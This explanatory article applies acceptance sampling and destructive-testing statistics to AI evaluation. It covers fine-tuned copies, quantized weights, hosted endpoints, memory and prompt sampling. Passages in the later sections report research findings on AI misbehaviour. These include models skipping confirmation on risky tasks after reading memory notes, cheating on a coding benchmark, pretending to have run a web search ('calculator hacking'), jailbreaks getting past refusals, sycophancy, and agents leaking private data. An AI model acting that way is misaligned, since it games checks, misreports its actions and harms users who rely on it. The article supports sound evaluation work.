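# Destructive testing and acceptance sampling in the evaluation of AI systems

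## How acceptance sampling works when testing destroys the item

Acceptance sampling is a quality control method in which a buyer or manufacturer tests a random sample of a batch and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. It suits cases where testing every item would cost too much or take too long, and it is hard to avoid where the test destroys the item. Ammunition is the standard example. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that test-firing every bullet would leave an army with none to ship, but if it tested none, it might discover the duds in battle.

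Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a comparable decision before each model release. Some of the tests they run beforehand change the model being tested or use up the test itself. For example, a developer may retrain a copy of a model to bring out abilities that the original does not show, or use secret questions that lose their value once they leak into training data. How far such tests can justify a release depends on which steps of the manufacturing argument still hold for a model.

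### Lots, samples and two kinds of error

Much of the vocabulary of acceptance sampling comes from Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Their employer wanted to spend less on inspecting telephone parts. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), Dodge and Romig date the method's central concept to 1924, and they had already published a sampling method in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). The method is therefore older than the wartime testing of bullets, which NIST describes as the original application. Dodge was also part of the small group that developed the Army's standard sampling tables during the Second World War, according to *Harold F. Dodge*, a biographical page of the American Society for Quality.

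The peacetime origin shaped the method. Dodge and Romig meant their 1941 tables mainly for properties that an inspector can check without damaging the item, because when a sample failed, inspectors checked every remaining piece in the batch and replaced the bad ones. If the test destroys the item, checking every piece would destroy the whole batch.

Dodge and Romig define a lot as a collection of pieces from a common source, with a common set of quality characteristics, that a producer offers for acceptance at one time. They advise against combining batches that differ in raw materials or manufacturing conditions. To choose a random sample, they describe an inspector mixing numbered chips in a bowl, one for each piece, and drawing some out. Each sampled piece either passes or fails. Under a sampling plan (n, c), the inspector tests n pieces and accepts the lot if at most c of them fail.

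Any sampling plan can lead to two kinds of error. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a lot whose quality is unacceptable, and the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a lot whose quality is acceptable. To calculate these risks, someone must first decide what share of bad items is acceptable and what share is unacceptable. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary upper limits are 10% for the consumer's risk and 5% for the producer's.

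Both risks follow from counting. Suppose a lot of N items contains D bad ones, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. A random sample of n items then contains exactly i bad ones with probability

C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n).

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. Adding up the probabilities from i = 0 to i = c gives the chance that the lot passes. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots that chance against the share of bad items in the lot. It starts at 1 for a lot with no bad items and falls as the share of bad items rises.

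A buyer would like the curve to drop vertically at the agreed limit, but only full inspection achieves this. Coming close requires a large sample, and a destructive test uses up every item in it. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with a lot of 500 items. The buyer wants to accept lots with 5% bad items about 95% of the time, and lots with 15% bad items only about 20% of the time. The plan (51, 5) comes very near to this. If the buyer wants the 20% limit to apply at 8% bad items instead of 15%, the plan becomes (226, 15). If the test is destructive, a buyer who accepts the lot is then left with 274 items instead of 449.

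Testing in two stages can reduce the number of items destroyed. For lots of 1,000, the plan (134, 3), which tests 134 items and accepts the lot on at most three failures, accepts a lot with 5% bad items slightly less than 8% of the time. A tester gets nearly the same protection by testing 88 items, accepting on at most one failure, rejecting on four or more, and otherwise testing another 88 and accepting if the total is at most four. On average this takes fewer than 134 items, whatever the quality of the lot. Two-stage testing is awkward when each result takes days to arrive.

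The choice of c also matters. Dodge and Romig compare several plans for a lot of 1,000 that all hold the consumer's risk to 10% when 3% of the items are bad. They calculate how often each plan would reject a lot from a factory that normally produces 0.45% bad items.

| Plan | Items tested | Chance of rejecting a lot from normal production |
|---|---|---|
| (75, 0) | 75 | 28.7% |
| (125, 1) | 125 | 10.9% |
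| (170, 2) | 170 | 4.2% |
| (210, 3) | 210 | 1.6% |

The plan that allows no failures uses the fewest items but rejects more than a quarter of the normal lots. At Bell, a rejection only meant more inspection, and the (170, 2) plan required the least total work. When inspecting the rest of a rejected lot would destroy it, a wrong rejection is a much more serious error.

The number of failures in a sample determines what happens to the lot. Dodge and Romig add that it does not serve to estimate the lot's quality, and NIST makes the same point. The buyer gets a procedure with known error rates over many lots, but a single acceptance is weaker evidence about that lot than it may appear.

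### What an unbroken run of passes rules out

Destructive testers often accept a lot only if no sampled item fails (c = 0), because they have few items to spare. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory report, deals with single-shot devices, which engineers cannot test-fire and then fly. Samples were so small that even one failure might imply an unacceptable failure rate.

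When c = 0, the sample passes only if every tested item passes. If each item independently fails with probability p, all n items pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p at 95% confidence, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%, so n must be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p). For a failure rate of 1%, Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives 298.07, so the tester needs 299 passes and no failures. 100 tests would be too few, because a process with a 1% failure rate would pass all of them about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

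The 95% means that a process with a failure rate of 1% or worse would produce 299 straight passes at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as the probability that the failure rate is below 1%, but calculating that probability also requires an assumption about how common good and bad processes were to begin with. Benedict calculates such probabilities for eight passes, assuming that every failure rate between zero and one was equally likely beforehand. After the eight passes, there is a 61% chance that the failure rate is 10% or less, a 25% chance that it is between 10% and 20%, and a 10% chance that it is between 20% and 30%.

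One run of passes also supports many claims. Five passes without a failure justify 5% confidence that the items are at least 99% reliable, 50% confidence that they are at least 87% reliable, or 97% confidence that they are at least 50% reliable. A report that quotes only one of these pairs can make the same five tests look strong or weak. Demanding targets soon become impractical. For a reliability of 99.9%, even at 70% confidence, Benedict needs about 1,200 items for each type of destructive test.

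The formula treats each test as an independent draw, which is reasonable for samples from a continuing process or from a lot much larger than the sample. When the sample is a large share of the lot, the tester has to use the hypergeometric formula instead.

### The items that are left

A destructive test uses up the sampled items, so the buyer cares about the remaining lot, the items left after sampling. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, show that the plans in the current international standard do not protect the buyer of a remaining lot. Their examples include testing whether seeds germinate and whether utility meters already in service still meet requirements.

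ISO 2859-2, Part 2 of *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), is the standard for lots that stand alone. The user specifies a limiting quality, the share of bad items at which a lot should have only about a 10% chance of being accepted. A table then gives n, the sample size, and c, the most bad items the sample can contain if the lot is to be accepted. The calculation behind the table counts bad items in the whole lot, including those in the sample.

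For a limiting quality of 2% and a lot of 90 items, the table prescribes the plan (50, 0). If all 50 tested items pass, 40 remain. A single bad item among those 40 would be 2.5%, which is over the limit, so the remaining lot is acceptable only if all 40 are good.

To find the probability of that, Bernburg and Klauenberg start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible number of bad items in the lot as equally likely before the test. A perfect lot is certain to pass. A lot with one bad item passes with probability 40/90, because the bad item has to be among the 40 that nobody tests. With two bad items the probability is (40 × 39) / (90 × 89), and so on up to 40 bad items. A lot with more than 40 can't pass, because at least one bad item must be in the sample. These probabilities add up to 91/51. The perfect lot contributes 1 to that sum, so after 50 passes the probability that the lot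 is perfect is 51/91, or 56%. The risk that at least one of the 40 remaining items is bad is therefore 40/91, or 44%. *Natural Induction* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gives the general formula for the probability that the lot is perfect under a uniform prior, (n + 1) / (N + 1), where n is the number of items tested and N is the lot size.

ISO lists a consumer's risk of up to 19.5% for this plan, above the nominal 10%. That figure is the chance that a lot of 90 with two bad items passes, whereas the 44% is the chance that a lot that has passed still contains a bad item. A lot with exactly one bad item shows the difference. At 1 in 90 it is within the 2% limit, so under the standard accepting it is not an error. But it passes only if the bad item is not in the sample, and the buyer then receives 1 bad item in 40.

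Bernburg and Klauenberg explain why the standard can't be repaired by running its calculation on the remaining lot. The number of bad items left equals the number at the start minus the number in the sample, so it depends on the outcome of the test whose error rate the calculation is meant to give. They know of no way to compute the risk by counting alone, so they use a prior.

Their remedy requires destroying most of a small lot. With the same prior, a tester who wants the risk below 10% must destroy 81 of the 90 items and can ship nine. Bernburg and Klauenberg's table, which uses one rule for all lots of 50 to 98 items, leaves only five. The table gives no plan for lots of fewer than 50. The problem is smaller in large lots. For 501 to 1,200 items, they require 132 tests, while ISO prescribes 125.

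Under the uniform prior, after fifty passes, an item picked at random from the remaining 40 is good with probability 51/52, or 98%. That is reassuring for a buyer who can tolerate an occasional defective item, but not for one who needs all 40 to work.

The 44% risk depends heavily on the prior, which describes what the tester knew about the lot before testing. A uniform prior treats a perfect lot as no more likely than one in which all 90 items are bad, and few people who know their supplier would agree. Berger and colleagues discuss alternatives, including one that puts extra weight on very good and very bad lots. With their formula, that prior gives a risk of about 25% in the example. Another gives a perfect lot a probability of one half before any testing, and the risk drops to about 2%. Bernburg and Klauenberg found their tables fairly robust to small changes in the prior, though they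 varied it only within one family of distributions. Their finding that a plan for the whole lot does not cap the risk in the remainder is solid.

### Lot acceptance tests, type tests and proof tests

Engineers break things for several purposes, and the word "test" covers reasoning of quite different kinds.

A lot acceptance test supports a decision about one batch. *Guideline for Sampling in the Commercial-Grade Item Acceptance Process* (1999), written for nuclear power plants by the Electric Power Research Institute, gives an example with 20 pressure switches. Inspectors check ten of them for properties such as accuracy and electrical rating. They take two apart to check the metal of the parts that hold pressure, which destroys the switches. They reject the lot if they find even one defect.

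Testing two switches out of 20 gives very weak statistical evidence. If five of the 20 contained the wrong metal, both tested switches would still pass 55% of the time. EPRI justifies the small sample by noting that all the switches come from one manufacturer and that the inspectors check six other characteristics on a larger sample. When every item comes from the same production batch, EPRI considers one destroyed item normally sufficient, a conclusion that depends mostly on knowing how the items were made.

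A type test is used to approve a design. Aircraft makers load components of the first few aeroplanes of a new model until the components fail, and those aeroplanes never carry passengers. Later aeroplanes carry passengers without undergoing such a test. The test result applies to them only if the factory builds them to the same design and standard.

A proof test puts every item under a load before use, which should expose weak items without breaking sound ones. A maker of pressure vessels, for instance, fills each vessel with water and raises the pressure above the level expected in service. Each vessel the customer receives has passed the test itself, so nobody has to infer its strength from tests on other vessels. However, the load may weaken a sound vessel, and this can be hard to judge in advance. EPRI gives the example of hardness testing, which leaves a small dent. In some parts the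 dent concentrates stress and may cause an early failure, while in others it has no effect.

### What the inference takes for granted

To reason from tested items to untested ones, a lot acceptance test needs five assumptions.

1. There is a defined lot. The tester knows which items the decision covers, and they share a source and conditions of manufacture. Items that someone adds afterwards get no support from the result. EPRI puts most trust in lots with a single production batch number, less in lots from a single manufacturer, and least in lots of mixed or unknown origin.

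2. The selection was random. ISO requires simple random sampling and, where a lot has distinct parts, a share of the sample from each part in proportion to its size. If the producer picks the items, or the inspector takes whatever lies on top, the formulas no longer give the risk.

3. The tested items represent the untested ones. This can fail even after a random draw, because some products are impossible to test in their final form and the laboratory breaks a special specimen instead. EPRI then wants the purchase order to require that the specimen is traceable to the same batch as the delivered items.

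4. Failure has a stable definition. Some requirements are numerical limits. For others, as Dodge and Romig note, inspectors compare the finish or colour of a piece with a standard sample, and that leaves room for the criterion to drift. Their theory also assumes that an inspector never overlooks a defect.

5. The untested items stay as they were. Firing one bullet does nothing to the others in the crate, and nobody reworks the crate between the test and the delivery. For lots that a producer submits again after a rejection, ISO has separate rules.

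A run of 299 passes is no evidence that the sample was random or that the items on the shelf resemble the ones in the laboratory. The tester has to establish both from records and knowledge of the process.

### Models in place of items

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to an input. A developer can copy them exactly, which removes the bullet maker's dilemma in its original form, because a tester can alter a copy as drastically as the test requires and leave the original unchanged. One common method is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. The test result then describes the altered copy, but users will get the released model, which has its own weights and settings. The hard part becomes determining whether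 the altered copy represents the released model.

AI evaluations also differ in what they measure. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find a security hole in a program when a user asks it to. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when left to choose, such as whether it breaks into a system it had no reason to access for its task. Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a system fail. Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so their inputs are not a random sample, and the formula (1 − p)^n does not apply when they find no failures.

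## Defining what is being accepted: weights, system or service

For an ammunition inspector, the item is a bullet and the lot is a production run of bullets. For an AI release, neither is obvious. Accepting "the model" could mean accepting a file of weights, the training process that produced them, the model's responses, or the whole product users deal with. The choice determines what a tester has to sample and how much a pass covers.

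| What the lot consists of | What the tester samples | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one set of weights | One copy | Every exact copy, run in the same way |
| Models that the same training process could have produced | Several models, each trained separately | Later models from the unchanged process |
| Responses of one model | Inputs, with one or more responses to each | Responses to inputs from the same source, under the same settings |
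| A deployed service with its prompts, tools, safeguards and memory | Sessions with the full product, in different states | Use of the service while its parts and its users' habits stay the same |

Weights, system and service are easy to confuse because one set of results can look like evidence about all three. A developer who runs 1,000 prompts through a new model has a sample of 1,000 responses, but has tested only one trained model and one configuration of one service.

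### Why one copy settles the question of copies

Copying makes the statistics much easier. In a lot of N bullets, the number of bad ones can be anything from 0 to N, and the tester samples to narrow it down. If the N items are exact copies, the number of bad ones is either 0 or N. The plan (1, 0) then accepts every good lot and rejects every bad one, as long as the test result for the tested copy is correct. Testing a second copy can help average out noise in the test, but it can't reveal differences between identical copies.

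A tester can confirm that two files of weights match by comparing their checksums, short codes that almost certainly differ if the files differ by even one digit. The same weights produce the same behaviour if everything else stays fixed. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from each of two small chat models, using the same weights and software and always choosing the most likely next word. Every new reply was identical to the original.

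Since the original file survives the test, there is also no remaining lot whose quality might differ from that of the whole.

Fine-tuning a copy is therefore closer to a type test than to lot acceptance. As with the aircraft components, the tester wants to learn about the design, not the share of bad items. After a type test, the factory must make later units match the specimen, and this step is often the weak point. For weights, the step is very secure because it consists of copying a file, and a checksum can verify the copy.

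Fine-tuning changes a model's weights before the tester measures it. A wing, by contrast, is still a production wing when its load test begins, and the load that breaks it measures strength it already had. Even light training can change a model's output detectably. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a copy of Meta's openly published model Llama 3 8B for a single pass through 1,000 examples. Their statistical test could then tell the copy's output from the original's more than half the time, even when they trained the copy on computer code and compared the two models on Wikipedia text. A copy taken shortly before the end of training also differs from the final model, though by less, as in the tests that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran on a near-final checkpoint.

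There is a reasonable case for calling this lot acceptance anyway. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples, so two runs with the same data but different seeds produce different models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three training recipes on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. At matched points in training, the share of unsafe replies differed by up to 2.3 percentage points between seeds, and the share of harmless requests refused differed by up to 8 points. A tester who fine-tunes 20 copies with different seeds therefore has 20 distinct items and can count how many show a dangerous ability. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders will fine-tune their own versions, so the lot that these 20 copies represent will exist.

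Training a model 20 separate times produces a batch of altered copies, but the acceptance decision is about the original. Outsiders also don't choose their training data at random. They keep whatever works, and they can copy one successful version as freely as the original. The developer needs to know how capable the most capable version could be, and the share of failures among 20 runs doesn't show that. Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much of a result is due to chance, but they work like extra specimens in a type test rather than a sample from a batch.

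### Accepting a training process

Chance in training matters more to a developer who wants to accept the training process itself, perhaps because it retrains a model every few months and wants an earlier approval to carry over. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a reason for caution in its title. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and those that work on one model may not work on the next model produced by the same process.

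To accept a training process, a tester has to sample whole models. By the formula for an unbroken run of passes, one passing model rules out, at 95% confidence, only processes that produce a failing model at least 95% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% or more takes 29 separately trained models with no failures. This is possible for small models, but the developer of a very large model usually has only one to test. EPRI accepted one destroyed item as sufficient when it knew that all the items came from the same production batch. A shared recipe is weaker evidence that two models are alike, because models made from the same recipe can differ by as much as *Safety for Whom?* measured.

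### Accepting responses

Most evaluations sample responses, so the item is one response to one input, and a failure might be a harmful answer. Responses to the same prompt can vary because chatbots usually pick each next word at random from a weighted list. A prompt refused on one run can therefore get a full answer on the next. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites work by Larsen in which changes to the random seed and to the setting that controls the amount of randomness flipped a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts.

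A pass then covers responses to inputs from the same source, provided the model runs in the same way. This is hard to ensure, even with the randomness switched off. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, set four models to always choose the most likely next word and ran them with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests the hardware handles together). The accuracy of one small reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of contest mathematics problems, had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of about 9 percentage points with the common 16-bit number format BF16 and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

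The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c), and different hardware adds numbers in different orders. When two candidates for the next word are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then changes too. In one case "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% on another. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three of them. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's figure was about 1 point. Averages over many inputs are therefore fairly stable, but a tester may not see the same response as a user.

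Users can't control this either. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines, which found that the variation in hosted models comes mainly from changes in server load, which change the batch size. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many others are using the service.

### Rounded weights

Many users never run the original weights, only a quantized version. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. A 4-bit version rounds each weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. For acceptance purposes, a quantized version is a new item, although developers and hobbyists often treat it as the same model.

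Kaya tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights and found that rounding the weights to 4 bits made one more likely to produce harmful content and another more likely to refuse requests. When given the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time originally and 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, according to an AI judge. Human labels suggested a larger increase of 19.4 points, though with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts not used to develop the test fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change.

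To check whether any change to the weights would disrupt a model's refusals, Kaya also added random errors the same size as the rounding errors. On average, these had almost no effect. Scaling the real rounding errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The shift depends on the particular errors that one quantization method makes in one model, so a tester can't predict it from the number of bits. Kaya concludes that each quantized version has to be compared with its original.

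For the 8-bit versions in the same study, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. A tester could reasonably treat the 8-bit version as equivalent when accepting a model on its overall rate of harmful replies, but not when relying on its response to a specific prompt.

A quantized model can still write well after becoming less safe, so its safety has to be tested separately. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the rate at which the model refused harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B that scored higher on text quality than the original. Seven of the nine came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.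 Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did much better, and Kaya also found no shift with it. Neither study included models with more than about 7 billion weights, so the size of these effects in the largest commercial models is unknown. The studies are good evidence that a pass for the original weights does not automatically cover a quantized version.

### What providers actually serve

Somebody who uses a model over the internet can't inspect the weights, but Gao and colleagues devised a way to test whether the service is running the published ones. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the published weights, collects about ten responses per prompt from each, and counts how often pairs of responses have the same character in the same position. If responses from different sources match less well than responses from the same source, by more than chance would explain,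 the service is running something different.

In the summer of 2024 they applied this to 31 endpoints (access points that companies sell to developers) for four Llama models, hosted by nine companies. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the output. In one case the difference was about as large as if the company had swapped in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. The test does not measure whether outputs are worse, so some of the 11 may have been just as safe as the original. Still, a safety result for Meta's weights would not automatically apply to them.

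The same problem can affect evaluators. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Research described in 187 papers had used these resellers. Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a check that compared their answers with the known response patterns of different models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Such checks can't prove which model a reseller is running, but an evaluator who uses an unofficial reseller may have tested a different item from the one named in the report.

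Official services change too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the service for its Claude models in August and September 2025. The service runs on three kinds of hardware. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

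In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's hosted models were working properly, but the products around them, chiefly the coding assistant Claude Code, had problems. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request, included a new instruction to keep messages short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later found that it lowered two models' scores by 3% on one test. An acceptance decision about the weights would have missed all three changes because none of them altered the weights.

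These parts also interact, so a developer can't accept the weights and the prompt separately and then combine the results. An AI agent is a model that can act through software tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and it receives a description of each one. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), for example, reports a case in which removing a tool the model had never used changed which actions it took. A test result for a service therefore applies to one combination of parts, and the developer needs a rule for which changes require a new test.

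### Memory carried between sessions

Many assistants now keep notes or records from earlier conversations, so two people who start with the same service can have noticeably different ones a month later, even if the weights, prompts and tools have not changed.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an innocent note can affect what a model does in a later session. The researchers gave Claude models harmless coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied that there was no need to keep asking. The model finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a change to a payment system, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem.

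Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 went ahead without checking in fewer than 1% of sessions. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of sessions and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. A tester who started every session with an empty memory would have seen almost none of this behavior. It occurred partly because the notes overstated what the user had said. An AI judge rated 93% of them as broader than the original instruction, and a typical one was an instruction never to ask for confirmation before acting. But these ratings did not reliably predict which models would act unsafely, so reading the notes can't replace testing the models with them.

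The effect varies between models. In another experiment, notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but barely affected Fable 5. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also finds that stored user profiles made some models, but not others, more prone to agree with the user. Liang and colleagues chose tasks to which the remembered preference did not apply and loaded the memory into every session. Their figures show how far behaviour can move, but everyday rates are probably much lower.

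Memory also grows, and its effects may grow with it. This is hard to measure because the requests an assistant receives also change over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over time whether or not the agent had a memory. To separate the effect of memory from that of changing requests, they saved the memory at regular intervals and tested each saved version on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if it drew on the memory and the same model answered the request safely without the memory.

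On simulated streams of office work, violations generally rose as memory accumulated. The rate reached 30% to 50% of test requests with systems that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a system that keeps only recent material. These rates apply to a fixed set of requests, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues do not offer them as estimates for ordinary use.

They also stopped the agent from saving anything during the tests. Otherwise each test request would have entered its memory and changed what they were measuring, which is a mild form of destructive testing. Saved copies of the memory solve this problem, just as copies of the weights do.

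The classical idea of a lot fits assistants with memory much better than it fits weights alone. A million users' assistants, each with its own memory, are distinct items that vary. With permission, a developer could draw some at random, copy their memories and test the copies. But the results would describe the assistants only as they were that day, and lot acceptance depends on the untested items staying the same, while these change with every conversation. A developer can approve the service for memories of the kind and size it has tested, and limit or clear memories that go beyond that. Testing only with an empty memory covers little more than a user's first session.

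### Accepting batches of labelled data

The classical method does transfer unchanged to one part of AI development, the labelling of training data. Developers often pay people to do this work, for example by marking the names of people and companies in news articles, and the labels arrive in batches. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting or rejecting each batch with a sampling plan. Each item is a labelled sentence, an expert checks the sample, and the risks are calculated with the same hypergeometric formula as for bullets.

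In one example, a batch with 2% errors should pass at least 95% of the time and a batch with 5% errors at most 20% of the time. In repeated simulations, plans with these limits almost always rejected CoNLL 2003, a well-known set of labelled news text in which earlier researchers had found errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences, or 6.4%. A plan with a single sample required 278 checks. A sequential plan, in which the inspector decides after each item whether to stop, needed about 92 on average. Estimating the error rate to within about 2 percentage points would have taken 288 or 443 checks, depending on the rate assumed in advance. On a set of film reviews with 2.0% errors, stricter limits of 1% and 3% gave mixed verdicts, as they should when the error rate lies between the limits.

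The consumer's risk, β, is the chance that a batch with an error rate at the unacceptable level is accepted. Klie and colleagues, who set it at 10% or 20%, mistakenly describe it as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level. This mistake does not affect their sampling plans.

The method works here because its assumptions hold. A batch is a fixed list, and a computer can draw from it at random. The expert reads the same labels that will be used in training, and reading does not damage them, so a rejected batch can be checked in full, as telephone parts were at Bell. Klie and colleagues recommend using whole sentences as the items to sample, instead of single names, because errors within a sentence tend to occur together. The experts also have to agree on what counts as a correct label, and the calculation assumes that they never overlook a wrong one.

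## Sampling a model's behaviour and what a run without failures shows

A tester can leave the weights alone and sample what the model does. The lot is then all the responses the model will give its users, and each trial is one prompt with one answer. Answers cost little to generate and testing uses up nothing, so the sample can be far larger than in ammunition inspection. But the failures developers fear most are very rare, and a large sample can give less information than its size suggests.

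### Two layers of chance

Chance enters each trial twice. Users happen to send some prompts and not others, and the model then picks its words partly at random. Suppose prompt i leads to a failure with probability p_i, and a tester collects K answers to each of n randomly drawn prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the variance of the failure rate measured on one prompt as

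Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / K.

Averaging over the n prompts divides the whole expression by n. Var(p_i) reflects differences between prompts, and the other term reflects randomness in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first data variance and the second prediction variance. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the prediction variance.

A model might fail half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 1%. With 1,000 prompts and one answer each, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.31 percentage points. With 100 prompts and ten answers each, the tester still has 1,000 answers, but the standard error is 0.73 points, about the same as with 183 prompts and one answer each. Even a million answers to the same 100 prompts would only reduce the standard error to about that of 200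 prompts with one answer each.

The effect on a run without failures is more serious. This model would answer 1,000 separate prompts without a failure about once in 23,000 attempts. But a sample of 100 prompts includes none of the bad 2% about 13% of the time, and repeating those 100 prompts will then never reveal a failure.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear. It collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts, repeated across eight model variants and three test conditions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the usual correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.171, or roughly 5. The audit itself calculates that the 8,830 responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, which makes its margins of error too narrow by a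 factor of 2.3. The main findings held in a reanalysis by prompt.

Prompts can be clustered too. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), benchmarks often take their problems from only 2 to 10 sources. With so few sources, the standard corrections understate the error. If each category of problem comes from a single source, the sample can't show how much sources differ.

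Sampling several answers to each prompt is the right way to find out how many prompts can fail at all. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares five answers per prompt with 150 on the same 5,694 safety prompts. For Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model from Google, the share of unsafe answers stayed at 0.63%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290.

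Prompts that a model complies with only some of the time matter mostly to somebody who can keep trying. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of them. Of the prompts that an attacker could exploit, 69% produced a compliant answer within five attempts.

### Whose prompts to draw

The result of testing on a random sample can depend on the population it is drawn from. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure 94% accuracy with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Photos in the proportions found in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, would give 90.7%. If the seller has promised 90%, the mix of photos determines whether the classifier passes.

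For systems such as driverless trains, Wiesbrock proposes describing how often each kind of weather, signal or obstacle occurs and how these depend on one another, then drawing test cases from that description. Someone has to supply the frequencies, and in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) take them from past data or business knowledge. They sample each type of case separately so that small but important groups are not left out by chance.

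A chatbot's developer already has a record of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used conversations that users had held with an earlier model. The researchers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the same grader counted them in real traffic after the release.

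Across three releases, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. That is useful, but for GPT-5.4, repeating the previous model's rates did about as well overall. The simulation did better mainly where behaviour had changed. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2.

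Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software around the model and the real software. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so old prompts were a fairly good stand-in for new ones. But the sample left out business customers, the coding product and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover them. Old prompts would also be poor predictors of how a model behaves if its new abilities attract new uses.

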